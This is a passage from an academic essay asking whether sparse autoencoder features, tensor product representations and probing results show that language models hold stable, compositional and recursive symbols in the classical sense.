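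The decomposition captured 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. To test whether it made sense, Leask and colleagues gave another language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to choose the original feature from five candidates. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which makes it less likely that the second SAE's division of the directions was merely convenient.

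However, these parts may not be constituents in the classical sense. The parts of the Einstein feature are a list of associations, and the feature for the Android operating system includes a part for Californian cities. Classicists don't need words to have parts, so they can accept a single feature for "Einstein". A single feature for blue squares is harder for them to accept, because "blue square" is a complex expression whose parts should be available to other expressions.

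Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others duplicated what it already captured, and some of these resembled several of its features at once. If a larger dictionary merges a smaller one's colours and shapes in this way, whether "blue" is a symbol depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, even though that choice doesn't change the model.

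### What makes a feature atomic

Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size gives the right units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every vector is a sum of at most K directions from a set of M, and that one can recover the strengths of those directions from the vector. They prove that, if the data are varied enough, these directions are the only efficient way to describe the vectors. No other dictionary of this kind can describe every vector with fewer than K features, and one with fewer than M features would need at least 2K for some vectors. They call the directions of the unique efficient dictionary atomic features.

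"Varied enough" means that every group of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary independently. A single blue-square feature can represent only one ratio of blue to square, so it can't replace separate atoms for blue and square when the ratio varies. The theorem doesn't apply to the toy experiment, because opposite directions in two dimensions cancel out, so one can't recover their separate strengths.

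Peng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. They use "molecule" to mean a learned direction that mixes several atoms. A small dictionary might have one molecule for pets. A medium one might have a pet-and-dog molecule and a pet-and-cat molecule, but no feature that is active for all pets. A large one would have separate features for pet, dog and cat. On this account, a general feature should disappear as the dictionary grows, then return as it grows further.

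They found an example in SAEs for Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2. The table shows how often the feature for an initial "a" was active on inputs with four different beginnings.

| Features in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row looks like absorption, with separate features for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" replacing the general one. The loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per input as the largest, so the main cause was probably too strict a limit on active features. More generally, about 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, which suggests that larger dictionaries don't simply divide every feature more finely.

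These results suggest that at least some unstable features come from a badly chosen dictionary. But Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models and have not yet tested the theory on a language model's residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries and concluded that adjusting size and sparsity was unlikely to be enough to fix it. Their largest dictionaries had about 65,000 features, a size at which Peng and colleagues may still expect molecules.

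Even in the ideal case, the theory doesn't completely fix what each feature contributes. Suppose dog implies pet, and let p and d be their strengths and a and b their directions. For any positive number λ,

$$p\,a + d\,b = (p + \lambda d)\,a + d\,(b - \lambda a)$$

The right side gives the pet feature extra strength whenever a dog is present and removes the same amount of pet from the dog direction. Both versions have the same features active on the same texts. The data therefore determine when the dog feature is active, but not how a dog's pet component is divided between the "dog" and "pet" features. Either division could be stable across contexts, and the classical standard requires only that stability.

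### Context-dependence in the model itself

Absorption and merged features are evidence against the SAE as an instrument. A result counts against stable symbols in the model only if it concerns the model's own vectors. The adjective experiment may be partly about those vectors, since neither interference nor absorption fully accounts for the losses. Another experiment by Bolik and colleagues suggests that changes in active sets often reflect real differences between vectors. They compared the overlap between the active sets for a category and its members with people's judgements of how typical the members are, such as a robin or a penguin as a bird. The overlap was essentially uncorrelated with these judgements, but agreed much better with the similarity of the model's own vectors. So the model's vectors for a yellow shovel and a shovel may be less similar than people would expect.

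But a different vector can still contain the same symbol. The "s" probe worked on words outside its training data, and Zhang and McCoy's subject swaps had nearly the same effect on ModernBERT's vectors in every sentence. Both results suggest that the parts contribute fairly consistently, although only for spelling and one sentence template. Adjectives could be tested similarly by training a probe for shovels on some phrases and applying it to others, then editing the direction it finds and checking whether the model's answers about shovels change equally in both sets of phrases. If the probe worked and the edits had the same effect, the model would have a stable symbol for shovels even though the set of active features changes.

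A classicist can also accept a lot of variation across combinations. A good knife is sharp and a good book is worth reading, but "good" may contribute the same meaning to both, that the object serves its usual purpose, with the noun supplying the purpose. If so, we would expect "good knife" to activate a constant part for "good" along with features such as sharpness, derived from the combination. The 40 to 80 per cent of features that typically remained active when an adjective was added might include such a constant part for the noun. Or they might mostly be features for objects or nouns in general, which would remain active even if the model no longer represented the shovel.

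## Whether order and nesting are represented

Parts with stable meanings still need an arrangement, and a representation can preserve their order but not their grouping. "Old men and women" has two meanings, depending on whether "old" applies to the women, but the word order is the same. Grouping also differs from recursion. A telephone number has groups, such as a country code and an area code, but no area code contains another area code, whereas a clause can contain another clause, which can contain a third.

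Evidence that a network represents order does not show that it groups words, and evidence of grouping does not show recursion. A network might store each word's position without grouping any words. Or it might have one slot for the subject of the main clause and an unrelated slot for the subject of an embedded clause. Those slots would be enough for sentences with one embedded clause, but not for sentences with another clause inside that one.

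### How one vector can contain a tree

A code that marks places by strength can't nest expressions, because two of the nested places get the same strength (ab and ba). Wattenberg and Viégas sketch a code without this problem, which replaces the numbers a and b with two fixed matrices. The vector for a pair with the parts c₁ and c₂ is

$$r = M_1 c_1 + M_2 c_2$$

Either part can itself be a pair. Applying the formula twice to four items gives

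$$[[A\;B]\;[C\;D]] = M_1M_1A + M_1M_2B + M_2M_1C + M_2M_2D$$

The result of multiplying two matrices generally depends on their order, so B and C now have different positions. Exchanging them changes the vector by

$$(M_1M_2 - M_2M_1)(C - B)$$

For example, let the matrices be

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Then M₁M₂ − M₂M₁ has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying C − B by this matrix only reverses the sign of the second entry, so the result is zero only if B and C are the same vector. The code can therefore distinguish "if A implies B, then C implies D" from "if A implies C, then B implies D". It also meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand that the same relation apply at every level, because it uses the same two matrices throughout.

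Reading the tree reverses the process. If M₁ and M₂ are random rotations, undoing the first one gives

$$M_1^{-1} r = c_1 + M_1^{-1}M_2\,c_2$$

The first term is the first part of the pair, which may be a whole clause that one can unpack the same way. The second term is noise, nearly perpendicular to any familiar vector. Wattenberg and Viégas compare the scheme to Tree-RNNs, networks that were popular shortly before transformers and built each phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. They suggest that a transformer could do something similar for small trees of fixed depth, since an attention head can read from grammatically related words, but they don't report evidence that any transformer does.

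A tensor product representation (TPR) can also contain a tree. In "Bill thinks that cats chase dogs", "cats" is the subject of the clause that gives the content of Bill's thought. Its contribution is

$$f_{\text{cats}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} \otimes r_{\text{content}}$$

Each level of nesting multiplies the code by another role vector, so the code's size grows exponentially with depth. If filler vectors have 200 entries and role vectors have 20, a simple clause takes 4,000 numbers and one level of nesting adds 80,000, far more than a typical activation vector holds.

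The table compares this growth with the growth of a dictionary of role-specific features, assuming 50,000 words and 20 roles at each level. It counts all positions down to the given depth, so the total at depth three is 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420.

| Depth | Positions | Role-specific features | Numbers in a nested TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 million | 4,000 |
| 2 | 420 | 21 million | 84,000 |
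| 3 | 8,420 | 421 million | 1,684,000 |

The matrix code needs only 20 matrices for all of this, and its vector stays the same size at every depth. But each word added to the sentence adds noise to the reading of the others. The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in the matrix code would also look much like the third column, with a separate echo feature for each word in each position.

Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026), in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, describe a trade-off between exact retrieval, size and the number of structures a memory can store. They calculate that a tensor product representation for trees of depth five, with vectors of 128 entries, would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers. Codes that compress every binding back to 128 entries avoid this growth, but with a thousand bindings in one vector, the signal is about 0.36 times as strong as the noise.

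Their own proposal keeps the memory the same size at any depth of nesting. It reserves certain directions for each context and binds a filler to the context by removing those directions from the filler's vectors. This loses information, so one can test whether "cats" is in a given position, but identifying an unknown word requires trying each item in the vocabulary. Pence and colleagues think this is a minor drawback, since other codes also have to compare a noisy result with a list of known items. The proposal might meet Van Gelder's standard, which requires a reliable way to recover the parts. However, removing two sets of directions gives the same result in either order if the sets are perpendicular. Left-within-right and right-within-left would then have the same representation, as ab and ba did, unless each level had its own directions.

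### Word order at the full stop

A vector can represent recursion in several ways, but the best evidence about sentence vectors favours plain word order. When McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to full-stop vectors, roles based on a word's position worked better than grammatical roles for sentences with varied syntax. They defined a word's grammatical role as its path to the main verb. In "The physicist said that the librarian recommended the important writer", the path for "important" runs from adjective to object to embedded clause to main verb.

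The test itself may have favored roles based on position, because the decoder used to score each fit had been trained to reproduce the original sentence word by word. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to produce the sentence's grammatical structure instead, either as nested brackets or as a tree of relations between words. Roles based on position still did best. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the full-stop vectors mainly encode sequence, and that the decoders may have learned to parse it.

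A classical parser has to contain a description of a sentence's structure, and an ordered list of words is not such a description, even though word order is enough to work out the grouping in these sentences. However, the comparison is less fair to a recursive code than to a flat one, because the fit gave every path its own role vector and did not require "object of the embedded clause" to share anything with "object of the main clause". If a model built the longer role from shorter ones, this fit would not have exploited that regularity.

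### Edits that respect sentence structure

The vectors at the words themselves seem to contain more grammar. In GPT-OSS-20b, roles based on the structure of the task gave the best fit, but roles based on place came close in the language tasks. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested whether their edits were really changing structure. Consider two sentences in which "popular" is the fifth word:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
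- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to "librarian" makes it the eighth word in both sentences. The adjective moves from a phrase inside the subject to the object in the first sentence, but from the object to a phrase inside the object in the second. If the model tracked only word order, an edit calculated for one sentence should work just as well on the other.

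The table shows how often each edit succeeded when McCoy and colleagues applied it to the sentence type it was meant for and to the other type. The ranges cover moves in both directions.

| Sentences and task | Matching edit | Mismatched edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, passive | 94–100% | 0–3% |
| Prepositional phrases, present tense | 100% | 0–7% |
| Relative clauses, passive | 99–100% | 0–53% |
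| Relative clauses, present tense | 98–100% | 4–61% |

The results for prepositional phrases clearly show that the model distinguishes two positions that have the same place in the word order. For relative clauses, some mismatched edits worked about half the time, so the results don't support the claim that edits succeed only when they respect sentence structure.

The partial successes might be due to word order, or to the model representing objects similarly at different levels of nesting. One of the pairs was "The miner who the careful professor stops advises the ambassador" and "The miner stops the careful professor who advises the ambassador". The ambassador is the object of "advises" in both, but in the main clause of the first sentence and the relative clause of the second. If the model represented the two kinds of object similarly, as we would expect of a recursive code, an edit meant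 for one would partly work on the other. McCoy and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The edits are good evidence for grouping, since the model has to register whether an adjective belongs to a phrase inside the subject or to the object. They are not yet evidence for recursion, because the roles came from a fixed list and a model with an unrelated slot for each role would pass the same test. McCoy and colleagues used varied sentences for the full-stop vectors, but none had one relative clause inside another, and they leave fillers with recursive structure to future work. Zhang and McCoy also used no recursive bindings.

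### Trees in the distances between words

An older line of research looks for the whole tree at once. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found that distances between word vectors in BERT, an early transformer, reflected the sentence's grammatical tree. In such a tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on. "The cat that the fox chases moves" has a link between "cat" and "moves", so they are one step apart in the tree although four words separate them. Their structural probe learns a matrix B for which

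$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d(i,j)$$

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words and d(i, j) is the number of steps between them in the tree. The probe joins the words with the smallest distances between them to recover the links. A later version, the polar probe, also uses the direction from one word's vector to the other's to recover the type of relation, such as subject or object.

The probes do much worse on difficult sentences than their average scores suggest, which weakens what looked like strong evidence for grouping. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained both probes on ordinary web text and tested them on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes tended to link words that were close together. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb by three words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy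 fell by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb often caused errors.

The probes became less accurate as nesting deepened, even when the linked words were adjacent. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested sentences with one, two or three nested clauses, such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", and looked only at the innermost subject and verb, here "fox" and "protects", which are always side by side. On these sentences, the probes did no better than distances between the unprocessed vectors. In the web text, the probes' advantage over unprocessed vectors had also disappeared for links ten levels down.

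Some of this may be due to the probe. Deep nesting is rare in web text, so the matrix B had few examples of it to train on. The predictability of the words hardly affected the probes, which is desirable in a measure of syntax. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) also reports signs of larger units, with probes detecting clause-level boundaries in all 13 models. A rough tree can therefore be read from the vectors, but its deeper branches are indistinct.

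### Matching brackets

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, and this is easy to check with strings of brackets. In ( [ { } ] ), each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The nesting depth after each of the six brackets is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on such strings, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models predicted at least 98 per cent of the long-distance matches correctly.

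Probes could estimate depth and distance in the tree from the models' vectors. But when Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that the probes used, performance hardly changed. In harder versions, with up to 40 types of bracket and 18 levels, removing the depth directions had no effect. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, however, lowered accuracy on long-distance matches by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

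Further edits showed that the directions for depth and distance do help determine where the attention goes, but the match itself came from a link between two positions in the text. Sharma and colleagues copied activations from an intact run into a damaged one. This restored none of the correct answers when the activations came from before the second layer's attention, and all of them when they came from after it. An SAE trained on such a model might well find a feature for "depth three", but switching that feature off might change very little.

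The same pattern appeared in artificial English sentences, where a verb had to agree with its subject across as many as three prepositional phrases. Blocking the attention link between verb and subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The models are tiny, and each task needs only one matching word, which suits a single link. A task that combines several parts of a clause might rely more on what the vectors contain. For brackets and agreement, though, the results support the idea that much of the syntax is in the connections between tokens.

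### Features for clauses

Direct evidence from SAE features is scarcer. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences that a reader can initially group in two ways. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma means that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. They looked for the SAE features with the most influence on which continuation the model preferred, mainly in Pythia-70M, and found several with a clear grammatical description:

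- one active at the ends of subordinate clauses;
- one active at the subjects of clauses such as "(that) the song was too long" in "The guitarist knew the song was too long";
- one active at objects and at nouns in prepositional phrases.

Changing the strength of such features changed which reading the model preferred, so they influence its interpretation and do not merely correlate with it. Unlike a feature such as cats-as-subject, each one represents only a role, and the word at that token supplies the filler.

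A row of active sets could represent nesting without any feature for depth. If another feature marked the beginnings of clauses, it and the clause-end feature would work like opening and closing brackets, and the rule that the last clause to open is the first to close would determine the grouping at any depth. Something in the model would still have to match the brackets, perhaps through attention links like those in Sharma and colleagues' models.

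Other findings fit the classical picture less well. Features for both readings were active at the same time, so the active set could not describe a single structure. When Hanna and Mueller asked the model a follow-up question about the sentence, it didn't reuse the features that had determined its earlier preference. A classical system that had parsed the sentence could have used the stored parse. Hanna and Mueller's two sets of features were also evidently missing important features. On a measure of how well each set reproduced the full model's preference, where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.20 and 3.48.

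None of these tests varied the depth of nesting. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) examines only categories such as noun and verb in Llama-3-8B, and leaves grammatical relations and causal tests to future work.

### Whether a limit on depth rules out recursion

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and some of the simplest ways for it to handle nesting need more layers for each extra level. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes one for brackets, which repeatedly compares each bracket with its nearest remaining neighbour and cancels matching pairs. In ( [ { } ] ), the curly brackets cancel first, then the square ones, then the round ones, so a string with D levels takes D repetitions. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result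 for non-recursive grammars of limited depth. The number of layers grows in proportion to the grammar's depth, and the number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes. Both results show that a particular design is sufficient, not that trained models use it or that no better design exists.

People have a limit on nesting too, which Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed on memory. Their answer relies on distinguishing competence, the rules a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker manages to do with limited memory and attention. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) traces this explanation of nested clauses to Victor Yngve in 1960 and to George Miller and Noam Chomsky in 1963. Sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" get harder with each level of nesting, and they get easier when the innermost subject is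 a pronoun, as in "The mouse that the cat that I chased bit died". Both facts make sense if the rules allow the sentence but memory fails. If the grammar banned the third level, such sentences would become unacceptable all at once.

A classicist who excuses people in this way can't count a depth limit against a language model without further argument. *Large Language Models as Proxies* argues that current models have no counterpart to the distinction between competence and performance, so they offer no good explanation of why each further level is harder. That is an objection to treating a language model as a theory of the human mind, but it doesn't show that the model's representations lack recursion. A conventional computer also fails on an expression too large for its memory, but the same program can handle deeper expressions with more memory, so we don't conclude that the program has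 a separate rule for each depth.

The classicist's excuse needs justification, though. According to *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025), which cites 2007 work by Fred Karlsson, a maximum depth of three is enough to model clause nesting in "Standard Average European" languages. A model trained on ordinary text could therefore do well with a separate set of slots for each of three levels. Under the assumptions in the table, it would have 8,420 positions, a large but finite number. Its limit would be one of competence, since extra memory would not give it slots for a fourth level.

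Behaviour gives only indirect evidence about which kind of limit a model has. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduced 360 sentences with one clause inside another, at six levels of complexity, and 9,720 questions about them. The design also contrasts plausible with implausible events, because a reader who loses track of the grammar can still guess that a cat chased a mouse. All six models did worse as the complexity increased, and the gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened, so the models seem to have relied more on guessing. We would expect this gradual decline either from a shared rule that gets noisier with each level, as in the matrix code, or from separate slots if the deeper ones had less training data.

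Stronger models have done much better than people on such sentences, so a language model can handle nesting that is too deep for most human readers. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) covers several difficult constructions, including clauses nested two deep. People averaged 28.3 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 88.9 per cent when it could reason in writing before answering. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Andrew Lampinen, in which a large model with a few examples in its prompt outperformed people on almost all types of nested agreement.

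Written reasoning resembles giving a computer more memory, because the model can store intermediate results in the text and read them back while its weights stay the same. If a model handled deeper nesting this way without further training, that would suggest a reusable procedure, at least for the model and its written notes together. It would be little evidence about nesting within one activation vector. In the 2025 comparison, written reasoning helped only models above a certain size, and it often didn't help with sentences that first suggest the wrong grouping.

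Training data may influence which solution a model learns. If every extra clause comes at the end of a sentence, subjects stay close to their verbs and a rule based on nearby words usually works. That rule fails when a clause separates a subject from its verb, so the model needs to group words. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that including such sentences in training led a language model to prefer rules based on hierarchical structure, which is again evidence for grouping.

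Recursion would show up as the same mapping from each level to the next. To test for it, we could fit a matrix that turns the vector for a word as the subject of a main clause into the vector for the same word as the subject of an embedded clause. In the matrix code, applying that matrix again would predict the vector for the subject one level further down, even for words and depths not used in the fit. If each level had its own set of slots, the prediction would fail. The test needs only three levels, two to fit the matrix and a third to check its prediction.

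## What a syntax of features would have to contain

A sparse dictionary lists directions, and a list has no syntax until something specifies how its items combine. To meet the classical standard, a description of a language model's states would need six things:

1. Fillers: a vocabulary of items, such as cats and dogs, that make roughly the same contribution wherever they occur.
2. Roles: a second vocabulary of positions, such as subject and object.
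3. Binding: an operation that joins fillers to roles and gives different results for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".
4. Unbinding: a way to recover the filler from the whole, given the role, that works for any filler.
5. Reuse: a way to put a whole expression into a role of a larger one.
6. Interpretation: a rule that leads from the parts and their arrangement to a meaning.

The last item is easy to forget because the first five concern only form. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates such a rule with arithmetic, where the value of x + y is the value of x plus the value of y, whatever expressions x and y are. English follows rules like this only in part, since "inoffensive" means not offensive but "inflammable" means flammable. For a language model, the rule would have to predict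 behaviour. If an edit moves "dogs" into the subject role, the model should answer "dogs" when asked who is chasing.

### A candidate formula

One formula covers the first four items:

$$x = W\,\mathrm{vec}(F A R^{\mathsf T}) + b$$

Here x is the activation vector, each column of F is a filler's vector, and each column of R is a role's vector. A is a table with a row for every filler and a column for every role. It has a 1 wherever a filler occupies a role, and almost all of its entries are 0. Multiplying the three matrices adds up filler ⊗ role for every 1 in the table, which gives a TPR. Then vec stacks the columns of the result into a single list, and W and b map that list to a vector the size of x.

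"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same F and R but different tables. With rows for cats, chase and dogs, and columns for subject, verb and object, the tables are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Let cats again be (2, 1), chase (1, 1) and dogs (0, 3), and let the roles be (1, 0, 0) for subject, (0, 0, 1) for verb and (1, 1, 0) for object. Then

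$$FA_1R^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\4&3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad FA_2R^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\\4&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Stacking the columns gives (2, 4, 0, 3, 1, 1) and (2, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1). If W changes nothing and b is zero, these are the two activation vectors.

Every row and every column of both tables sums to 1. The two sentences therefore have the same active fillers and the same active roles, and differ only in which cells contain a 1. In effect, A replaces the single active set of an ordinary SAE with one active set per role. A column can have several nonzero entries, so a picture of a red square and a blue circle could have one column with red and square and another with blue and circle.

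Each cell of A has its own direction in x, so an ordinary SAE could represent the same vectors with one role-specific feature per cell. The formula instead calculates those directions from shared parts. For 50,000 fillers and 20 roles, a million separate directions with 4,096 entries each would take about 4.1 billion numbers. If each filler vector has 200 entries and each role vector has 20, then F, R and W contain about 26 million numbers in total.

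Both McCoy and colleagues and Zhang and McCoy specified the table A for each input when they fitted formulas of this kind, and learned the other matrices through training. An SAE-like tool would have to infer A from x alone, perhaps by searching for the table with the fewest nonzero entries that still reconstructs x well. But that table need not match the grammar, because a common phrase like "chase dogs" could become a single filler, for the same reason that SAEs merge blue and square.

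The formula doesn't determine which vocabulary contains the roles. Transposing F A Rᵀ gives R Aᵀ Fᵀ, which has the same form with the two vocabularies exchanged, so "cats" could be the role and "subject" its filler. We call positions such as "subject" roles because of what we know about grammar, or because there are far fewer of them than fillers.

As McCoy and colleagues point out, a TPR allows a role to have a weighted blend of fillers, so the entries of A can also be fractions. This might suit the ambiguous sentences for which Hanna and Mueller found features for both readings active at once. However, a blend doesn't preserve which fillers belong together. An equal blend of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" gives the same table as an equal blend of "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs".

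### What the formula lacks for nesting

In "Bill thinks that cats chase dogs", "Bill" and "cats" are both subjects. With only one subject column and one verb column, the table is the same as for "cats think that Bill chases dogs". A separate column for embedded subjects would distinguish the two, but each further level of embedding would need more columns, and nothing in the formula relates the new columns to the old ones.

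Similarly, in the most successful fit to GPT-OSS-20b, each role combined two positions, the word's own and that of the token whose vector contained it. McCoy and colleagues treated each combination as a separate role in the vocabulary, so the fit doesn't show whether the model builds it from two simpler roles.

To reuse an expression, the formula needs another operation, which turns the finished expression into a filler:

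$$s = C\,\mathrm{vec}(F A R^{\mathsf T})$$

The matrix C compresses the clause "cats chase dogs" into a vector s, which has as many entries as any other filler, so it can fill the role of what Bill thinks. Applying the same C at every level would make the code recursive. It would also lose information, because C compresses six numbers into two in the example above, and 4,000 into 200 with the more realistic sizes.

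Pence and colleagues accept noisy retrieval because a system can match the result to a known item. This works for words, but a new clause would have no entry in the vocabulary. To recover "cats" from s, a model would have to unpack the clause approximately before it could match the word.

A transformer might avoid the compression by using its separate tokens. The role for what Bill thinks could contain a pointer to a token whose vector has its own table for "cats chase dogs". The description of the model's state would then consist of one table per token and the pointers between them.

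### Multiplying features

Among existing SAE designs, *PolySAE* seems closest to the formula because its decoder multiplies features. Besides the usual weighted sum of directions, the decoder has terms for pairs and triples of active features.

A separate direction for every pair would be far too expensive, since 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. *PolySAE* instead gives each feature a short list of numbers, typically 64. The decoder adds up the lists of the active features, weighted by their activations, and squares each entry of the total. For two features with activations zᵢ and zⱼ, and entries uᵢ and uⱼ in one place on their lists, this gives

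$$(z_i u_i + z_j u_j)^2 = z_i^2u_i^2 + 2z_iz_j\,u_iu_j + z_j^2u_j^2$$

The middle term is the interaction between the features. A final matrix turns the 64 squares into a change in the reconstruction.

The paper compares this design with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. One test measures how well a single feature can classify texts, for example by topic or programming language. The new design's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8 points higher, with similar reconstruction errors. The gain was about 12 points in GPT-2 Small but only about 3 in Gemma-2-2B.

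The strength of an interaction was also almost unrelated to how often the two features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06). For an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with how often they occurred together. Covariance is itself largely a measure of joint occurrence, which makes the difference between the two correlations less striking. The low correlation shows that the interactions don't just reflect how often pairs occur, but random interactions would have a low correlation too.

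Better evidence that some interactions are meaningful comes from a language model's scores for 70,000 of them. The scores rate how well each interaction matches the concept that its two features suggest together, such as gender reassignment surgery for the features "surgery" and "transgender people". About 12 per cent scored above 0.9 out of 1. The strength of this evidence depends on how many random pairs would score as highly.

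*PolySAE* also reports a steering experiment on GPT-2 Small. Adding its directions for "Canada" and "oil" to the model's state led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline, while the corresponding directions from an ordinary SAE led it to name the Trans Mountain pipeline. Across 324 combinations of prompt and concept, steering raised the intended word's rank in 230 cases and lowered it in three. Steering used only the sum of the two individual directions, without the interaction term. The result suggests that training with interactions produces better individual directions, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself multiplies features.

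Even if a model did multiply features, these products would not mark roles, because they are the same in either order. Giving the two orders different weights wouldn't help:

$$B_{ij}z_iz_j + B_{ji}z_jz_i = (B_{ij}+B_{ji})\,z_iz_j$$

Only the sum of the weights affects the result, and that sum is the same for both sentences. Wattenberg and Viégas note that an outer product of two vectors preserves order, because xyᵀ generally differs from yxᵀ. But this requires separate vectors for the first and second items, whereas *PolySAE* multiplies a single list of activations by itself.

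Adding role features to the list doesn't solve the problem either. If cats, dogs, subject and object are all active, multiplying the list of fillers by the list of roles puts an entry in all four of their cells in the table A, including cats-as-object and dogs-as-subject. "Cats chase dogs" should have entries only for cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object, but the lists don't determine which animal goes with which role.

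### Trees of features

Several newer dictionaries arrange their features in a tree, which seems closer to syntax. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, treat a child feature as a more specialised version of its parent and compare the relation to inheritance in object-oriented programming. Their SAE assigns most features a parent and lets a child be active only when its parent is. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a small SAE for general concepts such as dog and adds more specialised autoencoders for details such as breed. Matryoshka SAEs also encourage general features alongside specific ones, but without an explicit tree.

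These trees represent generality. A poodle is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal. In a grammatical tree, by contrast, "cats" is a part of "cats chase dogs", and neither is a kind of the other. An SAE that perfectly recovered animal, dog and poodle would have a good taxonomy, but it would still have no way to represent which dog chased which cat.

The relation between a category and its subcategories is easy to confuse with the relation between a whole and its parts, because both involve a rule about joint presence. Dog should be active whenever poodle is, and on Fodor and McLaughlin's version of the classical standard, "cats" must occur whenever "cats chase dogs" does. A tree-shaped SAE could therefore have a feature for the whole sentence as a child of the cats feature. But each feature in *Tree SAE* has only one parent, while a sentence has several parts. Allowing several parents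 would still not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because both would have cats, chase and dogs as parents.

Joint presence does not even establish that one feature is more general than another. Cao and colleagues found that a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active only when a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was also weakly active. The usual criterion therefore made the political feature a child of the time feature. To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. This removes the false pair, but a direction that helps reconstruct a concept could represent part of that concept instead of a more general one.

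Peng and colleagues tested how well SAEs recover hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, and their two largest dictionaries did best at every level. The features describe what is true of a text, even in the two hierarchies that resemble part-whole structure. "Ab" contains "a", but the features track the fact that a word beginning with "ab" also begins with "a". Similarly, a country contains its cities, but the features track the fact that a text about a city is usually also about its country. Peng and colleagues' theory still just adds the active features together.

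### Blocks as possible roles

Another group of designs replaces single directions with blocks, each of which is a small subspace. Its purpose is to represent concepts that need several dimensions, such as colours arranged in a circle. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes the activation vector as

$$x = \sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon$$

Here S is the set of active blocks, D_g defines the subspace of block g, z_g is a position in that subspace, and ε is an error. In a colour block, z_g would give the particular colour. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same principle and proves that, under its assumptions, a single block can represent a whole feature of this kind.

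Like the tree-shaped dictionaries, this design only adds its active parts. But it could accommodate roles, because a role in a TPR also occupies a subspace. Grouping the terms of the candidate formula by role gives each role a fixed matrix that turns the filler's vector into a contribution to x. One block could then represent the subject and another the object, with the position inside the block identifying the word.

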